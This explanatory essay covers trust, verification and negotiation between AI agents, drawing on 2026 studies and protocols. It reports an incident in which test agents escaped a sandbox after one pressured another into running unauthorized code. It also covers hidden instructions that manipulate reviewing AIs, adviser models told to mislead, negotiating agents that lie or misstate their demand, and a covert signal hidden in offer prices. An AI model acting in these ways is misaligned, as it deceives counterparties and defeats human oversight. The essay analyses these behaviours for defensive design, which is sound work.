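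### When the skeptic is a machine

B has some advantages over a human buyer. It can ask A a question about each of the 40 log files, run several copies of a model on the same problem, have Lean check a proof that no person would read, and keep an exact record of every job A has done.

But a message that fools B will probably fool every other copy of B. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, warns that a dishonest agent could hide instructions in its work to manipulate the AI system that reviews it.

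Copies of one model are also poor checks on each other if they share blind spots. Suppose each copy misses 20% of A's errors. If the misses were independent, three copies would all miss only 0.8% of the errors. But if 15% of the errors are of a kind that this model never detects, all three will miss at least 15%, so the second and third copies add little. B would do better to add a different kind of check, such as a trial on a copy of the server.

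### How models respond to advice

*Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky et al., 2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's internal models broke out of a test environment. One agent had reasoned that it should not harm real systems. Another then wrote "GO" on a message board the agents had improvised and set an artificial six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorization and ran unauthorized code.

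The researchers tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, on 24 tasks. The models had to find a safe download among malicious websites, pick the best offer without falling for a scam, or choose the one code change that fixed a security hole. Another model, GPT-5, advised them. It always had the right answer, but in some runs the researchers told it to mislead them.

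Without advice, the models solved about 71% of the tasks on average. Helpful advice raised this to 91%, and malicious advice lowered it to about 31%. Claude Opus 4.8's success rate fell by 75 percentage points on the website tasks but by only 10 on the code tasks.

The models could often tell good advice from bad when asked to rate it. On a scale from −1 (an action that defeats the goal) to 1 (the best action), they rated malicious advice −0.47 on average and helpful advice 0.54. They may still have misjudged many individual pieces of advice, but the averages suggest that models often follow advice without evaluating it.

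Robinson and colleagues therefore built a harness that separates the evaluation from the adviser's words:

1. One query identifies the action that the adviser recommends.
2. A second query rates that action without seeing the advice.
3. A third query chooses an action without any advice.
4. A formula updates a trust score for the adviser based on the rating. If the two actions differ, the harness follows the adviser only if the trust score is higher than the model's usual success rate.

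For example, suppose the model's usual success rate is 0.7 and the trust score starts at 0.5. A rating of 0.8 raises the trust score only to 0.66, so the harness ignores the advice. A perfect rating of 1 would raise it to 0.75, which is enough for the harness to use the advice.

With the harness, the models solved about 67% of the tasks under malicious advice and 74% under helpful advice. Both figures are close to the 71% they solved alone, so the harness protects them largely by making them ignore the adviser. If all tasks matter equally, the harness is worth using only when about a third or more of advisers are malicious. A simple warning that the advice might be manipulative raised the success rate under malicious advice by about half as much as the harness did, and lowered it under helpful advice by nearly as much.

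### Whether models check the right things

In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) tested the decisions without persuasion. They gave seven models 324 scenarios with imperfect partners. Each scenario stated how the partner behaved and what each action cost, so they could calculate the best choice at each of three stages. In 15 scenarios, the best first choice cost slightly more than another option but gave the model more information about its partner.

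| Model | All three choices were the best | Made the best first choice in the 15 learning scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 0 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 3 |

In one of the learning scenarios, two advisers each suggested a route, and Sonnet and Haiku booked both. Booking both had a slightly lower expected cost in the first round, 1.837 compared with 1.860 for relying on one adviser. But relying on one adviser would have revealed whether that adviser was right, which lowered the expected total cost over three rounds from 9.28 to 8.68.

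Several models also bought too many tests. In 32 scenarios the best first choice was not to test, but Sonnet bought a test in 29 of them and Gemini in 26. Of the models' 108 unnecessary tests, 61 would have been worthless even if free. B could make the same mistake when deciding about the repair. If no other check is available, a test that can only move its estimate from 70% to either 74% or 60% is worthless, because B would refuse the job either way.

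Knowing the exact probabilities doesn't prevent such mistakes. When Chu and Huang supplied them in 24 of the scenarios, GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six errors but made three new ones. B's operator could have B estimate the probability and let ordinary software calculate whether to delegate. The benchmark is also easier than real delegation, where partners' failure rates aren't published.

B would have to estimate those rates from A's record, but language models may neglect such records. *Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) trained two small models to answer questions with the help of two partners. One partner had been right in all five earlier rounds, and the other had always been wrong. The partners then swapped roles without warning. A model that relied on the record should have done much worse after the swap, but when the partners showed their reasoning,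 accuracy changed by at most about 5 percentage points.

The models seem to have judged the answers they were given, and they did not do this well either. When both partners were wrong, accuracy fell from 84–87% to 20–49%. Having a model assess the partners' records before it saw the new question helped. This raised one untrained model's score on coding problems from 50.0% to 75.7% when the partners gave only their answers.

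### What an agent card proves

B can find an agent to hire by reading agent cards, the self-descriptions that agents publish under the A2A protocol. Google Cloud lists card fields for an agent's name, provider, version and skills, and for signatures.

A signature shows that the card hasn't changed since the holder of a particular key signed it. According to AG2's developer guide *card signing*, this holds even for a stored or forwarded card. B must already know whose key it is.

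Red Hat's *Who really built that?* (2026) describes two checks on an agent's card. When developers build the card, a signature records which code repository and build process it came from, and a public log keeps the record. When the agent runs, a second check confirms that the card matches the program presenting it. Red Hat notes that neither check proves the agent has the skills it claims.

If A's signed card lists "payment failure diagnosis" as a skill, B knows only that whoever holds the key made the claim. That could help B in a later dispute, but B needs test results to know whether A can do the work.

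### A stated ground for each claim

Kadaboina (2026), in *Pramāṇa*, proposes an extension to A2A that attaches a checkable record to each important claim an agent makes. The agent must label the claim with one of four grounds, which, like the claim types in Basu's receipts, come from Indian philosophy. In the sale, they could look like this:

| Ground | A's claim | Check | Same result every time? |
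|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | The clock was 360 seconds slow | Fetch the record and compare the value | Yes |
| Citation | The manual defines this code as a rejected time stamp | Fetch the manual and find the quoted passage | Yes |
| Inference | The slow clock caused the failure | Repeat the reasoning from its premises | Only with a deterministic checker, such as a theorem prover |
| Analogy | This failure resembles one from March | Recalculate the similarity | Only with a fixed formula |

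If a language model judges the inference or the analogy, it may reach a different verdict the next time, even with the same settings. In that case, the record includes the model's name, input and verdict, so an auditor can repeat the judgment and see whether it changes. The analogy check also has a loophole, because if A doesn't state a similarity score, the claim passes as long as the software can calculate any score at all.

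The claim that matters most to B is that the slow clock caused the failure. A labels this claim an inference, so B knows it still needs testing. If A labelled it a measurement instead, the check should fail, because no instrument recorded the cause.

A could still publish a fake manual on its own website and cite it correctly. Kadaboina concedes that the system doesn't prevent this, so B should accept only sources it has its own reasons to trust. The same applies to A's claims about its own skills, which are citations with A as the source. An outside test of a skill, by contrast, counts as a measurement.

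### Matching the proof to the task

Tomašev and colleagues recommend agreeing on the evidence before the work starts. In what they call contract-first decomposition, B delegates a task only if it can verify the outcome precisely, and otherwise keeps splitting the task into smaller parts until it can. They describe four ways to verify a part:

- **Direct inspection** suits results that B can test itself. B could try the repair on a copy of the server.
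- **An outside auditor** can help when B lacks the expertise or the access, for example to review A's confidential security procedures.
- **A cryptographic proof** can show that A ran an agreed program correctly on data that B may not see.
- **A vote among several agents**, with payment for those in the majority, could settle a harder judgment, such as whether a report explains the failure clearly.

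Voting is the weakest of these if the voters are copies of one model, because they would all be rewarded for making the same mistake.

B would list the required evidence in its request, and an agent that couldn't supply it would have to decline the job. Tomašev and colleagues found no standard place for such evidence in A2A. They wrote before version 1.0, which was frozen on March 12, 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. But Kadaboina makes a similar complaint about the protocol's messages.

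Nobody has yet tested the proposed framework as a whole. Splitting a task also has limits. If a job has ten parts and each independently works 98% of the time, all ten work only 82% of the time, so B still has to test the assembled result. Open-ended research may not split into checkable parts at all, and Tomašev and colleagues say it needs either a highly trusted agent or expensive oversight. For small, routine jobs, the contract and checks can cost more than the job is worth.

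They also suggest that an agent put up a bond, which it loses if its work fails the check. In one of their sample bids, the price is $5.00 and the bond is $0.50. At those amounts, if worthless work costs the agent nothing to produce, B's check has to catch at least 91% of it to keep the agent from profiting on average.

### A claim passed from agent to agent

Suppose the shop's insurer has its own agent, C. C asks B what caused the failure, and B hires A to find out. A tells B that a signed measurement shows the clock was six minutes slow, and that A is 90% sure this caused the failure. B tells C, "The cause was a slow clock." C doesn't have the measurement or know that A was unsure, so it can rely only on B's word.

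When C delegates work to B and B delegates part of it to A, Tomašev and colleagues propose that B check A's work and send C its own result with A's signed statement. C checks B's part of the work and uses the signed statement to check that B verified A's part. C still depends on B's ability to judge A, so they suggest that a third party certify how B checks work. B may also prefer to leave out A's statement, because it would reveal B's supplier.

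Small amounts of carelessness add up along a chain of agents. In the earlier example, a passed check raises confidence in a claim from 50% to 98%. Suppose each agent that relays the result writes "verified" without looking at it one time in ten, and otherwise passes it on accurately. After one relay, a reader who sees "verified" should be only 89% confident in the claim. After two relays this falls to 83%, and after four to 73%, which is too low for B's unchecked repair.

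These losses don't occur if each agent passes on the original evidence with the claim. If the machine that measured the clock signed its reading with a key whose signatures anyone can check, C can verify the reading no matter how many agents passed it on. The reading proves only that the clock was slow, so C would still need the result of the trial on the copied server to know that the slow clock caused the failure.

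Sometimes B can't pass on the evidence, for example because the log files are confidential. For long chains, Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything done further down the chain or stop and ask a person for new authority. If B accepts liability, C can rely on B's promise to pay and no longer has to evaluate A.

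## Negotiating with another AI agent

Before paying for a repair, B can try it on a copy of the server. A diagnosis is harder to sell, because B can't test it without knowing what it is. Once B knows that the server's clock is slow, it can correct the clock without paying A. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a buyer can't tell what a piece of information is worth without seeing it, and after seeing it no longer needs to buy it.

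Suppose a correct diagnosis is worth $100 to B, a wrong one is worth nothing, and B thinks there is a 30% chance that A's is correct. B will then offer at most $30. If A knows that its diagnosis is correct and wants $60, it will refuse, although any price between $60 and $100 would leave both better off. An agent that is only guessing would take the $30. If B realizes this, it should offer nothing, since only guessers would accept.

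A warranty would help if B were honest. But B could fix the server, report that the diagnosis was wrong, and ask for its money back.

### Inspection in a sealed room

Companies that want to show each other secrets usually sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which protects the seller only if it can detect misuse and prove it in court. Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI*, propose letting two AI agents meet inside protected hardware, which can attest to the program it is running. For the diagnosis, it would work like this:

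1. A's operator loads the diagnosis and an agent into the sealed program. B's operator loads its own agent and sets a maximum budget.
2. A's agent shows B's agent the whole diagnosis, and B's agent evaluates it, for example on a copy of the payment server.
3. The agents bargain over the price.
4. If both accept, the program releases the diagnosis to B and the payment to A together.
5. If either declines, or time runs out, the program deletes everything and releases neither.

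Without the room, the seller in the model reveals nothing, because the buyer could use whatever it saw without paying. With the room, in the only equilibrium, the seller reveals everything and the buyer pays. The seller gets what it could earn from the information elsewhere plus half of the additional value from the deal. If A could earn $20 from its diagnosis without B, the additional value is $80, so the price is $20 + $40 = $60, and B keeps the other $40.

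This result assumes that the hardware is secure and that the agents serve their owners well. It also assumes that B's agent can recognize a correct diagnosis, since the room prevents theft but doesn't make a diagnosis easier to judge.

The arrangement can still work if B's agent makes some mistakes about the price. Suppose the information is equally likely to be worth any amount from $0 to $100, the seller's share is 60%, and B's agent misses the right price by a random amount. A's agent rejects every underpayment, so half the deals fail. Without a budget limit, B loses money on average once the errors range beyond $40 in either direction. With a limit of $60, B loses money on average only once they range beyond $60. But the model assumes that errors are unrelated to the complexity of the information, and real agents may make larger mistakes about complicated inventions.

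The trust base is mainly the hardware. Attackers have extracted secrets from such chips by measuring side effects of their calculations, such as timing. Stephenson and colleagues therefore suggest splitting a valuable secret among several hardware providers. In their example, any three of five providers could reconstruct the secret. They assume that three conspirators would have a 4.4% chance of being caught and that each would then lose $7.5 billion, so stealing pays only if the secret is worth more than about $1 billion. This threshold is proportional to the penalty, so if each lost only $75 million, it would be about $10 million. The calculation leaves out attacks by outsiders.

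### Whether an agent can tell that the room is secure

A language model can't sense what machine it is running on, and anyone who controls its context can write that the room is secure.

*Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026) tested how models respond to such statements. Ten models each played the agent of an inventor whose potential buyer asks about the invention. Over a total of 2,000 runs, the researchers varied the statements about security in the context, and another model scored how much each reply revealed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

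| What the context said | Average score |
|---|---|
| There is no secure room | 0.303 |
| The room is secure | 0.445 |
| The room is secure, and its attestation passed | 0.468 |
| The room is secure, but its attestation failed | 0.091 |

The bare claim that the room was secure raised disclosure by almost half. A passed attestation added very little on average, but its effect varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 0.237 to 0.640 when the attestation passed, while GPT-4o's fell by 0.531. A failed attestation reduced disclosure in all ten models. Bottazzi and Park conclude that models can detect danger signals but can't reliably verify safety.

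None of the models was in a secure room, and the attestation results were invented, so the study measures reactions to text. A model might also stay quiet for reasons unrelated to security. Even so, A's operator shouldn't leave this decision to the model. Ordinary software can check the attestation's signature and load the diagnosis only if the check passes.

The agents must also take advantage of the room once they are in it. Bottazzi and Park had earlier let AI players of the board game Diplomacy negotiate in such rooms. They expected more alliances, but the players formed fewer and weaker ones.

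### Whether an AI can forget

A human buyer who has heard the diagnosis can't choose to forget it. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) points out that game theory usually assumes players remember everything they have seen and done, which need not be true of AI agents. B could have a fresh copy of its model inspect the diagnosis, then delete the copy if B decides not to buy.

*Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (2024) tried this in a simulated marketplace. Agents could inspect information before buying it and forgot whatever they didn't buy. Buyers got better results when they could inspect the information first.

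In a real sale, B's operator could save the context or keep a hidden second copy, and A would see no difference. B's promise to forget is a claim of ignorance, so it has the same weakness as A's claim that it hasn't seen B's price. An AI agent is easier to confine than a person, but its forgetting is credible only if something A trusts controls every copy and everything the copies send out, as the hardware does in the sealed room.

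Deletion is also useless if B's agent can send a message first. Suppose there are 1,000 possible causes of the failure. B's agent could end the talks with a final offer between $20.00 and $29.99, and use the last three digits to tell its owner which cause A named. The program must therefore keep failed offers secret. It should also announce all failed talks at the same fixed time, because an agent could send a signal by choosing when to walk out.

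### Disclosure on condition

The sealed room protects information that is for sale. Negotiators may also want to prove a fact that isn't for sale but can't be proved without exposing something else.

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) uses the example of a territorial dispute. The numbers here are added. North and South both want a territory worth 100, and a war would reduce each side's payoff by 10. A strong South would win 70% of the time, so it expects 70 − 10 = 60 from a war. A weak South would win 30% of the time and expects 20. North thinks there is only a 10% chance that South is strong. Offering South 60 would always avoid war and leave North with 40. Offering 20 gives North 74 on average, because South is probably weak and would accept, so North offers 20. If South is strong, it fights, and North expects only 20 from the war.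 Both would have preferred a split of 70 for South and 30 for North.

South could prove its strength by letting North's inspectors see its army, but they would also discover a weak point in its defences. If North then attacked the weak point, South would lose 25 and end up with 45 instead of 70. South does better by keeping the inspectors out and fighting, which would leave it with 60.

In the proposed solution, each side hands its decisions to a device that responds to the other side's device. South's device admits the inspectors only if North's is committed to the 70–30 split and to leaving the weak point alone. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can support any efficient agreement that gives each side at least as much as it could secure if the others tried to punish it. An agreement is efficient if no alternative would make one side better off without making another worse off.

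The result depends on the strong assumptions that nobody can disclose a false fact, that commitments are binding, and that each side's device can recognize what the other side's device is committed to. If North could break its commitment, it would attack the weak point as soon as the inspectors reported back. The theorem also shows only that an efficient agreement is possible. There are usually many such agreements, and two agents that insist on different ones can still fight.

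The devices could be computer programs that simulate each other before deciding. Two such programs might simulate each other forever, so each has a small probability of cooperating without further simulation. This makes them slightly exploitable. If the probability is 1%, a cheat can gain at most about 2% of the highest payoff in the game.

Reading a program can also reveal the secrets inside it. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that copies of the agents inspect each other inside a sealed box, which deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out anything the other side refused to disclose. They acknowledge that neither human institutions nor the AI systems of the time had the abilities their theorem requires. Attestation can now show which program is running, but if the program is a neural network, nobody can read its commitments from its weights. A more practical approach is to put the commitment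 in a short ordinary program around the model, such as the rule that releases a diagnosis only with the payment.

Researchers are also working on verifiable disclosure. The Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure announced its launch on November 9, 2026, with a £2.4 million grant from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, part of the agency's nearly £50 million *Scaling Trust* programme. The centre gives the example of a supplier whose agent makes claims about the supplier's production, emissions and finances to a manufacturer it has never dealt with. The records behind the claims are confidential. The centre hypothesizes that cryptographic proofs about such records will let agents reach agreements they otherwise could not.

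### Bargaining without proof

AI agents can often reach a deal without proofs. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), nine models bargained over the quantity and price of a wholesale order. Only the buyer knew whether its customers' demand was high or low. The agents agreed in 98.9% of negotiations and achieved 95.4% of the possible gains when they could send messages, compared with 96.4% and 92.8% when they could exchange only numerical offers.

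Unsupported statements therefore made only a small difference to whether the agents agreed. But this game required little trust. Both sides knew the production cost, retail price and profit formulas, so a seller could tell whether an offer was profitable without believing anything the buyer said. B can't judge the sale this way, because the value of the diagnosis depends on whether A is right.

Buyers in the experiment also had a reason to mislead. A buyer with high demand can get better terms by pretending its demand is low, and such buyers did this in about 14% of their turns on average. A seller should therefore give less weight to a buyer's claim that its demand is low.

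Claims about patience deserve similar doubt. Both agents' prompts specified how much each side would lose from delay. Buyers got 71% of the gains when the seller had much more to lose from delay, and 40% when the buyer did. An agent can therefore gain a lot by convincing the other side that it is in no hurry, whether or not that is true.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested bargaining with real goods. Claude agents represented 69 of the company's employees in an office marketplace, each with a budget of $100, and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without human intervention during the negotiations. Anthropic also ran parallel versions of the market, including two in which Claude Opus 4.5 represented some people and the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 represented others.

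Opus, the stronger model, got better terms than Haiku. For the same item, it earned $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. Opus sold one broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. Yet people rated the deals almost equally fair, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a scale with a midpoint of 4. Of 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred Haiku's results.

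So if A tells its owner that it got a good price, the owner's satisfaction is poor evidence that it did. Comparing the deal with what other agents got for similar items would be a better test.

The agents also made things up. While arranging for somebody to spend a day with a dog, one agent said it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects that Claude was imitating a person online. The lie was harmless, but the other agent had no way to check it, and couldn't have checked a false statement about the bicycle either. The participants were colleagues who knew they would meet to exchange the goods, but agents acting for strangers can't rely on that.

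### What an honest agent can keep back

An honest agent doesn't have to answer every question. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a buyer who hopes to pay $500 but would pay $1,000 if necessary. The buyer's agent needs to know the $1,000 limit to decide when to walk away. If the seller's agent knew it too, it could hold out for nearly $1,000.

The buyer's agent can honestly say "I won't discuss my limit", but it would be lying if it said "I can't pay more than $500" when its limit is higher. It can still open with an offer of $500, because in making an offer it states only what it will pay now.

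The lie may not even help the buyer. If the seller needs at least $700 and believes the lie, the seller leaves, and the two sides lose a deal worth $300 between them. If the seller doesn't believe it, the buyer gains nothing. If the buyer then pays $700, the seller knows the statement was false and has less reason to believe the next one. The lie helps only if the seller believes it and would accept $500 or less, and the buyer can't be sure of this in advance.

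An agent that refuses to state its limit can reveal it, just as Smith's students revealed their grades by hiding them, unless it would refuse whatever the limit was. A counterparty can exploit this by demanding proof. Suppose half of all buyers would pay up to $60 for a diagnosis and the other half up to $100. A seller who can't tell them apart earns $60 per buyer by charging $60, but only $50 on average by charging $100. The seller therefore charges $60, and a buyer with the higher limit pays $40 less than that limit.

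Now suppose buyers can prove their limits. The seller charges $59 to anyone who proves a limit of $60 and $100 to everyone else. Buyers with the higher limit lose their $40 saving without having revealed anything. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) finds the same effect in a general model, where being able to show evidence can leave the informed side worse off in some equilibria.

Proofs that each reveal very little can also reveal a lot together. If B proves whether its limit is above $500, then whether it is above $750 or $250, depending on the first answer, and keeps halving the range this way, ten answers will locate a limit between $0 and $1,000 to within a dollar. B should therefore decide before the talks how many such questions it will answer.

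The seller has the same problem. Stephenson and colleagues note that proof that something is possible can be valuable to a rival, as it would have been if the Manhattan Project had announced a controlled nuclear chain reaction. If A proves that the payment failure came from a wrong setting on one machine, B may be able to find the slow clock itself. But proving too little can mislead the buyer. In their example, a buyer who wants a forklift gets proof that the product can lift 10,000 pounds, then discovers that it has bought an elephant. The sealed room has an advantage here because B's agent can examine the whole diagnosis before deciding what to test.

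Even true statements can steer the other side. In an example from *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026), a cautious player picks the option with the best guaranteed result. The second player truthfully commits to what it will do if the first picks the alternative. This makes the alternative look safer, so the first player switches, and the second player's payoff rises from 2 to 3. A skeptic should therefore ask why the other agent disclosed a particular fact, even one with a perfect certificate.

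More openness doesn't always produce better deals. Erdogan and colleagues gave ten models different amounts of true information about the other side. In one test, two agents traded resources. Telling each agent the exact values the other placed on the resources, rather than only which one it valued more, raised Claude Sonnet 5's share of the possible gains from 72% to 86% but lowered GPT-6 Sol's from 98% to 91%. In an auction, giving exact values instead of rankings lowered Claude Opus 5.5's share from 95% to 64%, because the agents demanded prices that the other side wouldn't meet. The information was correct in every case, so better certificates would not have prevented these losses.

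An agent can also keep a fact back until it is safe to reveal. Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, describe a buyer who urgently needs a web domain for a product launch. If the seller learns of the deadline before the price is fixed, it could ask for more. Once the price is fixed, the buyer can mention the deadline, and the two may find that both want to close quickly.

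They tested this with pairs of people who negotiated the sale of a domain. After each pair agreed on a deal, a language model interviewed each side in confidence and proposed a revised deal, which replaced the original only if both accepted. Both accepted 87% of the time. The revisions rarely changed the price and mostly added other terms. Neither side had to prove anything to the other, but both had to trust the model with their secrets. In the sale between A and B, B could wait until they have agreed on a price before saying that the shop's busiest day is tomorrow.
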